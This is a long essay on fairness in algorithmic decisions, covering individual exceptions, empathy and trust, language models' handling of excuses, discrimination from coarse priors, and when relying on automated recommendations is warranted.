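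Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, a deployer must assess the possible harm before using a model, justify how individualized the model is, and show that the model's uncertainty affects the decision or is reported to the person making it. A decision subject could challenge the decision in three stages, modelled on American employment discrimination law. First, the subject shows that the deployer failed in one of these duties. Second, the deployer may answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately. Third, the subject can win by proposing an alternative that avoids both problems.

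Treating people as possible exceptions would shift the burden of proof. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The court consulted a risk score, calculated by a secret method, before sentencing him to six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, partly because he could have denied or explained the information about him in the risk report. Cen and Raghavan object that this left Loomis to find the fault in a system he could not examine. They would have required the court to show that the score suited his case.

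### Forecasting and trustworthiness

The hospital stays matter to the court partly because they may change the prediction. In *The Empathy Gap*, D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022) argue that some circumstances matter even if they don't change the prediction. Their main example is a woman, GH, who wrote to a newspaper advice column in 2020. Four years earlier she had missed three payments on her student overdraft while in an abusive relationship. She had no money of her own, and her maternity pay went straight to her partner. The bank recorded a default. She learned of it after leaving him and repaid the debt at £60 a month, but her credit score still prevented her from buying a home for herself and her son.

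With more data, a model might learn that missed payments during an abusive relationship do not predict missed payments afterwards. It would then raise GH's score, but only because this made its forecasts more accurate. If the abuse made no difference to the forecast, the model would give it no weight, whereas D'Cruz and colleagues hold that it excuses her either way. A fact can also predict behaviour without excusing it. Some football fans might repay more reliably when their team is winning, but nobody would accept a losing streak as an excuse for missing a payment.

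They make the same point with a friend who promises to collect you from the airport but doesn't come, because their partner has had a severe allergic reaction and needs to go to hospital. The friend broke the promise but is no less trustworthy. You might trust them less if they had left their partner to fetch you. Another friend arrives on time but is less trustworthy than they seem, because they only remembered when a radio programme happened to mention airports.

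Assessing a person's trustworthiness requires understanding why they acted as they did, as well as predicting what they will do. D'Cruz and colleagues think this understanding takes empathy, which lets us see a situation from the other person's point of view. They accept that algorithms often forecast better than people, but conclude that someone capable of empathy should take part in any decision that amounts to judging a person's trustworthiness.

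It is less clear what that judgement should change. If the friend's partner had an allergic reaction every month, you would still think well of the friend, but you would book a taxi instead of relying on them. Likewise, a bank might excuse an applicant whose illness causes missed payments but still estimate the chance of repayment at 80%, below the 91% it requires. D'Cruz and colleagues reply that people inevitably experience being called too risky as a judgement of their character, and that lowering a score for an excusable lapse is unjust. This is a good reason to remove the default from GH's record, but a weaker one for a bank to make a loan it expects to lose money on. GH's default was excusable, and she would probably repay a new loan, because the abuse has ended and she has paid the debt.

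D'Cruz and colleagues also suggest using forecasts to find out what help would work. A court could predict which defendants would be more reliable if they got a text reminder or a taxi voucher, without judging their character.

### Whether a language model could do the listening

Unlike a credit score, a language model can take in GH's explanation. In *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024) asked GPT-4 about a job candidate whom an employer had rejected for a gap in employment. The candidate had been caring for a dying parent. GPT-4 recommended leaning towards reconsidering the candidate if the rest of the application was strong.

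Kidder and colleagues do not count this as empathy. By their definition, an empathizer shares some of the other person's feeling, imagines the situation as that person experiences it, and keeps a separate sense of self. They contrast empathy with correlational prediction, which compares a person with similar people in past data, and theory-based assessment, which applies general ideas about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. People can combine all three ways of judging others, but on this account a language model has only correlational prediction.

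They expect models to be as accurate as people, and perhaps more so, so their argument depends on how a decision is made rather than how accurate it is. To honour the right to be an exception, a decision maker must let the person's circumstances influence the decision, which is impossible with a coin toss.

A language model could pass that test by changing its recommendation in response to the explanation about the dying parent. Kidder and colleagues answer that a human judge can get to know someone in person, while a model depends on descriptions. But many loan officers see only a file, and a bail hearing may be too short for a judge to learn much more than the file contains.

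### How well models recognise excuses

Recent studies find that models respond to excuses, but unreliably. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave ten everyday policies to 303 people and 13 models, the newest of which included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a shop accepted returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt had arrived torn. About 73% of people would have accepted the return, but the models usually refused. People were also more flexible about smaller breaches, and 79% would have given welfare benefits to a family one dollar over the income limit. Most models refused almost regardless of the breach's size.

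Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference, but training GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations of their choices cut the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 43 to 16 percentage points. On policies it had not been trained on, the gap was 24 points. The rigidity of such models is therefore not fixed. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgements about whether someone had broken a rule depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording, much as people's do. A model may be able to identify the purpose of a returns policy and still refuse to make an exception.

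Legal experiments also find models strict. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, whereas professional judges showed the opposite pattern. In a 2026 lecture, Posner described similar results from later experiments, including one in which human judges sometimes made legal or factual errors and the models made none (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). However, the model may have been right to disregard the sympathetic portrayal, because a defendant's likeable personality does not excuse a war crime.

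In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested excuses more directly. They asked 32 models to rate people's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high, in stories that varied whether someone acted under pressure, foresaw the outcome or could have prevented it. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same rating as human experts 58% of the time, where random guessing would score about 25%. Most models matched the experts' exact ratings less often for blame than for responsibility, but were better at ranking people by blame than by responsibility.

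The researchers also altered the internal signals for these factors in five small models. Altering the signals for intention and duty changed the models' judgements most consistently. Altering the signal for whether a person could have prevented the outcome had the fewest reliable effects, although this factor is central to GH's excuse.

The way people explain themselves can also affect how they are judged. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models blamed narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves, and became sceptical when they justified themselves. Someone who still feels guilty about missing payments she couldn't afford could be blamed more for saying so.

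In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement typically left 70% to 80% of verdicts unchanged, and for 15 of the models it made verdicts harsher on average. The simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own. Wu had given each juror a background and political views to act out, so some of this may imitate human bias. The cases were deliberately debatable, so an unchanged verdict does not necessarily mean the model missed a good excuse.

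A model may also miss a defence because it has only the prosecution's account of the facts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested small models on 3,412 real Korean cases that had ended in acquittal. An earlier method wrongly convicted 83% of these defendants. When the researchers had the model also argue as a defence lawyer at each stage, this fell to 17%. But in a separate test that included guilty defendants, adding the lawyer reduced wrongful convictions from 53% to 11% and raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34%. The average of the two error rates fell only from 29% to 22%. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that much of the improvement came from raising the threshold for conviction.

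These studies weaken the claim that machines cannot respond to excusing conditions. Many of the models tested are no longer the newest, and Yu and colleagues found that larger open models agreed with people more, so performance may well improve. Better performance would not answer the objection to the method, though. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that even a machine that predicted exactly how a good judge would rule would be relying on patterns in legal texts, not on the kind of reasons a valid judgment needs.

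Kidder and colleagues leave open whether empathy is valuable in itself or only for what it helps us find out. A sufficiently good model could replace empathy if its only value is in finding things out. But if empathy is valuable in itself, a court or bank that insists on it may have to accept more wrong decisions, and would need to say how many it would accept.

### Biased empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is a poor guide to moral decisions. It works like a spotlight, showing us one person's troubles while hiding statistics and everyone else. We also empathize more easily with people like ourselves. D'Cruz and colleagues accept this objection for decisions such as how to distribute disaster relief, but reply that a spotlight is what we need when judging one person's character.

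That answers the complaint about numbers better than the complaint about bias, because people don't empathise equally with everyone. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites studies in which more attractive defendants received lighter outcomes and judges favoured members of their own ethnic group. Suppose loan officers recognise half of the good excuses from applicants like themselves and a fifth of those from others. More people get a fair hearing than if nobody listened, but the officers have created a new inequality. Kidder, in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, concedes that biased empathy can lead to biased trust, and adds that con artists can exploit empathy.

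### Exceptions that nobody can identify in advance

Cen and Raghavan admit that it is usually impossible to know who the exceptions are. If a bank could list them, it would correct its rule. So it is hard to see how a decision maker could establish that someone is not an exception, and a court that took the presumption literally might never be able to apply a rule.

They answer that the right requires care in proportion to the harm, not certainty. Part of that care is requiring stronger evidence before doing serious harm, which the threshold already does if it weighs the harms of each kind of error correctly. The right also requires the judge to ask whether the probability is reliable for this person and whether an important fact is missing. Often the simplest way to find the missing fact is to ask the person. But people can invent excuses, and the earlier broken-leg example showed that a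 judge who accepts too many false exceptions does worse than the formula.

### The cost of individual attention

A lender with 100,000 applicants that used the strict threshold from the first loan example would refuse about 77,000 of them. Reviewing each refusal for 20 minutes would take nearly 26,000 hours, about a year's work for 15 people. If applicants challenged 5% of the refusals and the lender reviewed only those, one person could do the work in a year.

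Cen and Raghavan allow for this by matching the effort to the harm and letting deployers plead a lack of resources. Both concessions have drawbacks. Reviewing only challenged decisions would miss people who don't know there is anything to challenge. GH didn't know until she had left her partner. A deployer that bought a model to save on staff could always say it lacked the staff to check the model's decisions.

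### Human generalisations

People generalise too. A loan officer who refuses everyone with a recent default treats GH the same way the credit score did. Cen and Raghavan reply that human mistakes are more varied. If loan officers at three banks each had an independent 30% chance of accepting GH's excuse, she would have about a 66% chance of convincing at least one. If all three banks used the same model and it rejected the excuse, she would have no chance.

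But variety also makes decisions arbitrary. The Houston magistrates gave similar defendants different judgements, and a defendant cannot try another magistrate as a borrower can try another bank. The argument from dignity also applies beyond data-driven rules. Legislators wrote the rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *Woodson*, and a defendant jailed on a magistrate's hunch about young men has as much reason to ask for individual consideration as one jailed on a score.

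## How caution and coarse categories produce discrimination

Varshney and Varshney argue that discrimination does not require ill will. In their model, a decision maker who only wants to avoid serious mistakes, and weighs them the same way for everyone, still treats two groups differently because they know one group in more detail. How cautious the decision maker is determines which group is treated worse.

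### Categories in place of people

In their referee example, each player fouls on a certain share of plays, and that share is the right prior for judging the player's next play. But referees can't remember a separate figure for every player. Varshney and Varshney cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can keep seven categories in mind, give or take two. So the referee sorts players into a few types, such as clean and dirty, and uses each type's average foul rate as the prior for everyone in it. Engineers call this rounding quantization, and the result is a quantized prior.

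To measure the harm from rounding, let q be a player's true foul rate and a the rate the referee assumes. A missed foul is misplaced trust and costs C, and a wrong call is misplaced distrust and costs D. If the referee sets the threshold for a, let f(a) be the chance of penalising an innocent play and m(a) the chance of missing a foul. The expected cost per play is

J(q, a) = D(1 − q) f(a) + C q m(a).

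The Bayes risk error is the part of this cost that comes from using the wrong prior:

d(q, a) = J(q, a) − J(q, q).

The bank that misjudged its applicants suffered the same kind of loss.

If the categories are chosen optimally, adding one never increases the average error, because the referee could always leave it empty. In Varshney and Varshney's examples, every extra category reduced the error, and going from one to two reduced it by a very large amount.

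### Why the familiar group gets more categories

The model produces discrimination once the referee sorts two groups separately. Varshney and Varshney assume people do this with race because psychologists think we notice race almost automatically, especially when we lack the time or motivation to think hard. They also assume the two groups have the same mix of clean and dirty players. The referee must then divide a limited number of categories between the groups.

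Suppose that half the players in each group foul on 20% of plays and half on 60%. Two categories describe a group exactly. With only one, the referee has to use the average, 40%, for everyone in the group. If a wrong call counts as one unit of loss and a missed foul as four, using the average adds about 8.1 units per 100 plays. Suppose the referee has three categories to divide between the two groups, and judges 75 plays by one group for every 25 by the other. Using a single category for the rarer group adds about 2.0 units per 100 plays overall, while using a single category for the more common group adds 6.1, so the referee does better to use two categories for the more common group.

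How finely referees categorize players depends on whom they deal with, and people tend to mix with their own race. The model therefore predicts that white referees will have finer categories for white players, and black referees for black players.

Fryer and Jackson (2008), in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, reach a similar conclusion about hiring. In their example, an employer has met 90 white workers and 10 black workers, half of each group highly skilled. The employer sorts them into three categories, trying to make the people in each as alike as possible. The best way to do this is to separate skilled from unskilled white workers and put all black workers together, so a skilled black applicant looks only average.

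This result depends on the employer having a reason to track race. If only skill mattered, two categories, skilled and unskilled, would describe everyone perfectly. In Fryer and Jackson's example, sorting by skill is better once predicting skill correctly is worth more than 1.8 times as much as predicting race correctly. The referee could likewise use two categories, 20% and 60%, for players of every race, and would then treat both groups alike. Limited memory causes the disparity only if the referee also sorts by group.

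Fryer and Jackson warn that their result does not always hold. Meeting more members of a group can make predictions about them less accurate, because the best way to sort everyone else into categories changes too.

### The referee's calls

Suppose the referee has two categories for the familiar group and one for the other. What the referee sees of a play is a noisy signal that follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for an innocent play and on 1 for a foul. Unlike a high credit score, a high signal counts against the player. The referee should call a foul when the signal is above

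½ + ln[ (D/C) × (1 − a)/a ].

The table shows what happens when missing a foul is four times as bad as a wrong call.

| Group | True foul rate | Rate assumed | Threshold | Innocent plays penalised | Fouls missed | All plays penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Familiar | 60% | 60% | −1.29 | 90% | 1% | 95% |
| Other | 20% | 40% | −0.48 | 68% | 7% | 73% |
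| Other | 60% | 40% | −0.48 | 68% | 7% | 83% |

If each player is involved in the same number of plays, the referee calls fouls on 67% of plays in the familiar group and 78% in the other. The cleaner player in the other group suffers most, because the referee penalises 68% of that player's innocent plays, compared with 31% if the referee knew the player's record. The dirtier player in that group benefits, because a referee who knew that player's record would penalise 90% of their innocent plays.

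Changing the costs can reverse the disparity:

| Cost of a missed foul : cost of a wrong call | Familiar group penalised | Other group penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 67% | 78% |
| 1 : 1 | 37% | 32% |
| 1 : 4 | 11% | 4.6% |

At four to one, the referee should call a foul whenever the probability of one is above 20%. If the referee knows only the average for a player's group, that probability starts at 40%, so an unclear play usually leads to a penalty. Detailed knowledge mostly helps the cleaner players, because it gives the referee a reason to let them off. At one to four, the referee needs a probability of 80%, so an unclear play goes unpunished, and detailed knowledge mostly helps the referee catch the dirtier players. A precautionary referee is therefore harsher on the less familiar group, while a dauntless one is harsher on the familiar group.

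The point at which the disparity reverses depends on how often players foul. Varshney and Varshney find that if every foul rate from 0 to 100% is equally common, it reverses when a missed foul and a wrong call are equally bad. If most players foul on fewer than half their plays, a missed foul has to be somewhat worse than a wrong call before the other group comes off worse. In this example, it has to be about 1.4 times as bad. At that ratio the referee penalises 44% of plays in each group, but the cleaner player is penalised for 6% of innocent plays in the familiar group and 28% in the other. An audit that compared only the overall penalty rates would miss this difference.

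### From disparities to motives

Varshney and Varshney apply the model to several studies in which people treated members of other races more harshly. In one, when cities added police officers of one race, arrests of people of other races rose, but arrests of people of the officers' own race changed little. The effect was stronger for minor offences, where Varshney and Varshney presume that the prior counts for more than the evidence. Other studies found similar patterns in vehicle searches, hiring and referees' foul calls in the National Basketball Association. The model produces this pattern only if people treat misplaced trust as worse than misplaced distrust, so Varshney and Varshney infer that referees, police officers and hiring staff follow the precautionary principle.

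That inference depends on the model being right, because other motives could produce the same records. A prejudiced referee could know every player's foul rate in both groups but treat a missed foul as 4 times as bad as a wrong call for players of one race and 6.8 times as bad for the other. This referee would also penalise 67% of plays in the first group and 78% in the second. A referee who knows all the foul rates but finds the second group's behaviour harder to read might do the same, since doubt would again lead to a penalty. As Varshney and Varshney acknowledge, the studies don't record who committed a foul or carried drugs, so a high rate of penalties could mean more wrong calls or fewer missed fouls.

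Comparing officers of different races rules out the explanation that police search one group more only because it carries contraband more often. If that were so, black and white officers should search the group equally. Antonovics and Knight (2009), in *A New Look at Racial Profiling*, found that Boston officers were more likely to search a driver of a different race from their own. Varshney and Varshney cite this study to support their model, but Antonovics and Knight attribute the pattern to officers' preferences. They say they ruled out differences in what officers of each race know, an explanation close to the model's. Anwar and Fang found that Florida state troopers of different races searched differently, but found no evidence that the troopers differed in prejudice.

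### Referees whose mistakes are known

The NBA now reviews referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games and publishes which were wrong. *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals* (Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, 2022) uses these reviews to study 15,978 decisions from 2015 to 2019. Referees called 3,161 fouls, of which 165 were wrong, and let play continue 12,817 times, of which 1,068 were wrong. Referees were no more likely to call a foul, or to call one wrongly, on a player of another race. But when a referee let play continue, the decision was 2.2 percentage points more likely to be wrong if the player was of the referee's own race, a relative increase of 27%.

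The coarse-category model predicts the opposite. In the four-to-one example, 10% of the referee's decisions to let play continue are wrong in the familiar group and 13% in the other, because the referee judges familiar players more accurately. For the prejudiced referee above, the figures are 10% for the favoured group and 7% for the other. The NBA referees' mistakes therefore look more like favouritism than ignorance of the other group, although such simple favouritism should also have affected the number of fouls called.

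The bias also depended on who else was officiating. Black referees let black players off more often, except when both their colleagues were white. White referees favoured white players only when both their colleagues were black. If the bias came from a limit on memory, it should not depend on a referee's colleagues. About 80% of the decisions concerned black players, so a white referee who learned players' habits on the court should have known black players in more detail than white players.

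These referees don't seem precautionary either. If what they see follows normal curves like those in the example, but with a clearer signal, their errors imply that they treat a wrong call as about three times as bad as a missed foul. This fits their incentives, since Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found that wrong calls reduced a referee's chance of working in the playoffs, while missed fouls had no clear effect. However, referees may behave differently at the end of a close game, and the league counts a decision as wrong only if the video is conclusive.

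The NBA study that Varshney and Varshney relied on covered 1991 to 2003, when crews with more white referees called relatively more fouls on black players. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2013), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, found that this bias lasted until the press reported it in 2007 and then disappeared. They think the most likely explanation is that referees changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias. The news coverage might have made referees less precautionary or motivated them to think about players as individuals, though it can't have enlarged their memory. In the model, either change could remove the gap in fouls called.

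### Evidence from shops and banks

Evidence from hiring better supports the idea that people judge their own group more accurately. Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2023), in *Discrimination in Hiring*, studied 48,755 new salespeople at an American retailer, where managers hired more people of their own race than other managers in the same store did. If managers simply preferred their own race, they would accept weaker candidates from it, who would sell less on average. If they were better at judging their own race, those hires would sell more on average and their sales would vary less.

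For black and Hispanic managers and workers, the variance in sales was 18% lower when manager and worker were of the same race, which suggests better judgement. For white and black pairs, several causes seemed to cancel out. Benson and colleagues also describe a study in which Indian lenders gave more loans to borrowers of their own religion or caste, on more varied terms, and had fewer defaults from them. A lender who could distinguish between those borrowers in more detail would produce all three results. But neither study shows whether the advantage came from finer priors or from a better reading of the evidence.

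Varshney and Varshney's referee knows the other group's true average, but real decision makers may not. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, found that managers whose early black hires did badly later hired substantially fewer black workers for a long time. Such a manager judges a whole group by a few people and then, by hiring fewer people from that group, sees little evidence that could correct the judgement.

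Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel find that people also tend to distort evidence about a person to fit the stereotype of that person's group, and that removing this distortion can greatly reduce discrimination without making judgements less accurate. The model leaves this out, since its referee sees every play equally clearly and errs only in the prior.

### Models with little data on a group

A computer can store millions of categories, but it needs data for each one. *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination* attributes coarse priors to limited training data as well as limited human memory, so its argument should also apply to statistical models.

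Suppose that two groups of loan applicants are each half one type, which repays 95% of the time, and half another, which repays 75% of the time. A bank's model has enough records to distinguish the types in the first group, but gives everyone in the second the average, 85%. The model is calibrated for both groups. If the bank requires a 91% chance of repayment, it accepts half of the first group and nobody in the second. If it requires 80%, it accepts half of the first group and everyone in the second. Both thresholds are precautionary, so caution alone does not determine which group does worse. Here the less familiar group does worse only when the threshold is above its average.

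Using the few available records without averaging would cause other errors. If the model had records of five past borrowers of each type in the second group, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of the reliable five had defaulted, which would put that type's observed repayment rate at 80% or lower. There would also be a 24% chance that all five of the riskier borrowers had repaid. The bank could therefore refuse the reliable type or accept the riskier one by chance.

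Evidence about an individual may also be less informative when the model or the reader has seen few similar people. Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* describes someone who reads applications and knows the schools and referees of only some candidates. A fair-minded reader should give less weight to a letter from a stranger. Suppose two candidates each have a 50% chance of being suitable, and both have glowing letters. Suitable candidates are 15 times as likely as unsuitable ones to get such a letter from a referee the reader knows, but only 5 times as likely to get one from a stranger. The letters raise the candidates' chances of being suitable to 94% and 83%, so only the candidate with the familiar referee passes a 91% threshold.

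A lender could check for these effects by randomly removing most of one group's records from the training data, retraining the model, and counting how many more good applicants from that group it refused. If the refusals rose, collecting more data would help the model tell the group's good applicants from its bad ones, which lowering the threshold would not do.

The right remedy for human decision makers also depends on the cause. Benson and colleagues argue that software giving managers better information about candidates would increase both diversity and productivity if managers judge candidates of other races less accurately, but not if they simply prefer candidates of their own race. Racial quotas would raise productivity if managers were prejudiced but lower it if they lacked information. But software trained on a store's past hires may not supply the missing information, because it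 has the fewest records for groups that managers seldom hired.

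## When reliance on an automated recommendation is warranted

People who receive a score for a job candidate or a defendant can rarely check how the software produced it, but they still have to decide whether to follow it. They could set the score aside until somebody shows that it is safe, as a precaution, or follow it by default because such scores are often more accurate than human judgement. With either default, they still need to know what evidence would justify relying on the score in a particular case.

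### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to plan on it working, perhaps with some doubt that it will. Trust is harder to define. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A pilot who trusts an autopilot may have no time to engage it, and a clerk may follow software they distrust because their employer insists.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but disagree about what. Annette Baier's influential answer is that we trust people when we rely on their goodwill. An alarm clock that fails to ring can disappoint us, but it can't betray us the way a friend can by breaking a promise.

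If Baier is right, nobody can trust a machine that has no goodwill. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches this conclusion after considering three accounts of trust. One requires goodwill and another requires a commitment to do what one ought, and AI has neither. On the third account, trusting someone means predicting that they will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan argues that this is reliance rather than trust. Ryan also fears that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

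Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that a machine ought to do what its function requires, just as a heart ought to pump blood. They answer the objection that a machine cannot betray us with Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. We can predict the sandwiches, but we have no right to feel betrayed if they stop coming, because the colleague never owed us any. If betrayal depends on what someone or something ought to do, a machine with a function could betray us too.

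A loan officer does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that a machine must be competent before anyone should depend on it. The dispute matters more for deciding who is responsible for mistakes. A model can't compensate a wrongly refused applicant, even if it ought to have worked, so the applicant's complaint is against the bank.

Kelp and Simion's account also shows why a machine's purpose matters. They accept that YouTube's recommendation system could be entirely trustworthy at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. A lending model could likewise be very good at protecting the bank's profits but poor at finding everyone who would repay.

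### Trust that follows trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, thinks we should want more trust only in the trustworthy, rather than more trust in general. Organisations that introduce AI often hope to increase trust in it, but people can trust too much, as those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. O'Neill recommends asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She might trust a certain teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She also objects that polls about trust ignore whether the trust is well placed. The survey in which most people distrusted algorithms' decisions, for instance, doesn't show whether their distrust was mistaken.

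Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, which is different from the calibration of a model's probabilities. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also vary with the task and the circumstances, as it does in O'Neill's example of the teacher.

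In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust in a system warranted if it results from the system's actual trustworthiness, so that making the system worse would reduce the trust. Suppose a loan officer follows a model because its interface looks professional. Even if the model is excellent, the officer's trust matches its quality only by luck and is unwarranted, because the officer would trust the model just as much if its predictions were poor. A bank could test whether its officers' trust is warranted by giving them a weakened model in a practice session and seeing whether they followed it less.

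Jacovi and colleagues add that trust needs an explicit "contract", a statement of what people are trusting the system to do. Evidence that the system will do it can come from its reasoning or its results. Similarly, we may trust one doctor for citing respected studies and another for a long record of correct diagnoses.

Even when a person's trust in a model is calibrated and warranted, whether they should rely on it depends on the alternative. Relying on a model that is right in 70% of cases makes sense if the alternative is right in 60%, but not if the alternative is right in 80%.

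### When the person and the model disagree

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 80% of cases and a model does so in 85%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases we would expect these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 680 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 170 | 30 |

The person and the model disagree in 290 of 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 170 of those, or about 59%. Always following the model gives 850 correct answers. Each override adds a correct answer if the model was wrong and loses one if it was right. Overriding therefore helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the disagreements the person chooses to override.

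If the person overrode the model in 100 disagreements chosen at random, the model would be wrong in about 41 of them, and the total number of correct judgements would fall to about 833. If the person could find 100 disagreements in which the model was wrong 60 times, the total would rise to 870. The person can't identify those cases just by believing that the model is wrong, because they presumably believe that in all 290 disagreements.

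*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. People usually kept their own answers when the AI disagreed, and the averages imply that they were right about 43% of the time when they did. Overriding the AI at random would have been right about 38% of the time, so people had some ability to spot its errors, but too little to make overriding worthwhile.

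### Conditions for reliance

A better overall record is a good reason to follow a model only if the record applies to the case at hand. A decision maker has good reason to rely on a recommendation when:

- the system does better than the available alternative on cases of this kind;
- the case resembles those on which somebody tested the system;
- the system's stated confidence is calibrated;
- the costs built into the recommendation match those of the decision;
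- somebody can notice and undo mistakes.

An automated recommendation should be compared with whatever would happen without it. If a hospital's patients would otherwise see an exhausted doctor, the hospital should compare a diagnostic model with that doctor, not an ideal one. The comparison also has to be made separately for each kind of case. Suppose two thirds of a bank's applicants have salaries and the rest are self-employed. A model that is correct for 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones is correct 85% of the time overall. A loan officer who is correct for 80% of each group should follow the model for salaried applicants only. The bank would then be correct 90% of the time, more often than with the model or the officer alone.

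A good record may not extend to unfamiliar cases. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a test supports trust only if its cases represent those the system will handle, conditions have not changed much since the test, and the test measures what people trust the system to do. A lending model tested in a boom may not be as accurate in a recession. The bank can check by comparing new applicants with those in the test and recent results with older ones. If the model fails this check, its recommendation may still be correct, but the bank can no longer rely on the 85% figure. The officer's 80% may not apply either if the officer has never lent in a recession.

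Calibrated confidence can help a person pick out doubtful recommendations without any special insight. Suppose the model in the disagreement example is 95% confident in half the cases and 75% confident in the other half, and is right that often. The person is still right 80% of the time in both halves. When the model's confidence is 95%, they disagree 115 times and the model is right in 95 of them. When its confidence is 75%, they disagree 175 times and the model is wrong in 100 of them. A person who follows the model only when its confidence is 95% gets 875 answers right, compared with 850 if they always follow it. This works only because the model's confidence varies from case to case.

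A recommendation also depends on somebody's view of how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the model recommends lending or refusing, half of the applicants would repay, and the model and the officer are each as accurate about repayers as about defaulters. The model's recommendations give both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer. Following the model would cost 825 units per 1,000 applicants, whereas refusing everyone would cost 500. Lending only when the officer and the model both recommend it would cost 310. The officer should therefore refuse whenever the two disagree, even when the model recommends lending and is probably right. The test of being wrong more than half the time assumes that both mistakes cost the same. If the model supplied a calibrated probability instead of a recommendation, the bank could apply its own threshold.

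Mistakes do less harm if people can notice and reverse them. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks partly because it takes them back without asking questions. A lender can offer something similar by hearing appeals, or by starting with a small loan when it is unsure about an applicant. Reversibility is not necessary, since a surgeon may reasonably rely on a well-tested diagnostic model before an irreversible operation. But it gives some protection if the deployer is wrong about the other conditions. When mistakes are permanent or hard to see, as wrongful refusals usually are, the deployer needs stronger evidence before relying on the recommendation.

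One officer's experience is too limited to provide that evidence. In 100 cases, the officer and the model in the example would disagree about 29 times, and the model would be right in about 17 of those disagreements. If the two were equally accurate, the model would still do at least that well 23% of the time. The deployer therefore has to pool results from many officers. Showing individual officers how each case turned out may increase their reliance on the model without making their judgements much more accurate. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) found that such feedback increased people's use of AI advice more than explanations did, but improved their predictions only modestly.

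### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed way to measure it. Ten of the studies used only the recommendation and the final decision, so they could not distinguish people who followed the model from people who already had the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start.

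Another ten studies also used the person's first answer to calculate how often people switch to a correct recommendation when their first answer was wrong, and how often they keep a correct first answer when the recommendation is wrong. In the disagreement example, someone who accepts 80% of the correct recommendations must resist more than 28% of the incorrect ones to do better than always following the model.

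A single score that combines accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice can be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Giving people more detailed advice with explanations raised their rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. But with advice this accurate, people can improve their score just by following it more often. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

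Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that accounts for what the person could have known. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI, and compare it with the share in which an ideal decision maker with the same information would do so. If the model's confidence is 95% in half of the cases and 75% in the rest, the ideal decision maker would follow it in 115 of the 290 disagreements, or 40%. They would still follow 20 wrong recommendations and reject 75 correct ones. The usual definition counts all 95 as failures, although nobody with the same information could do better.

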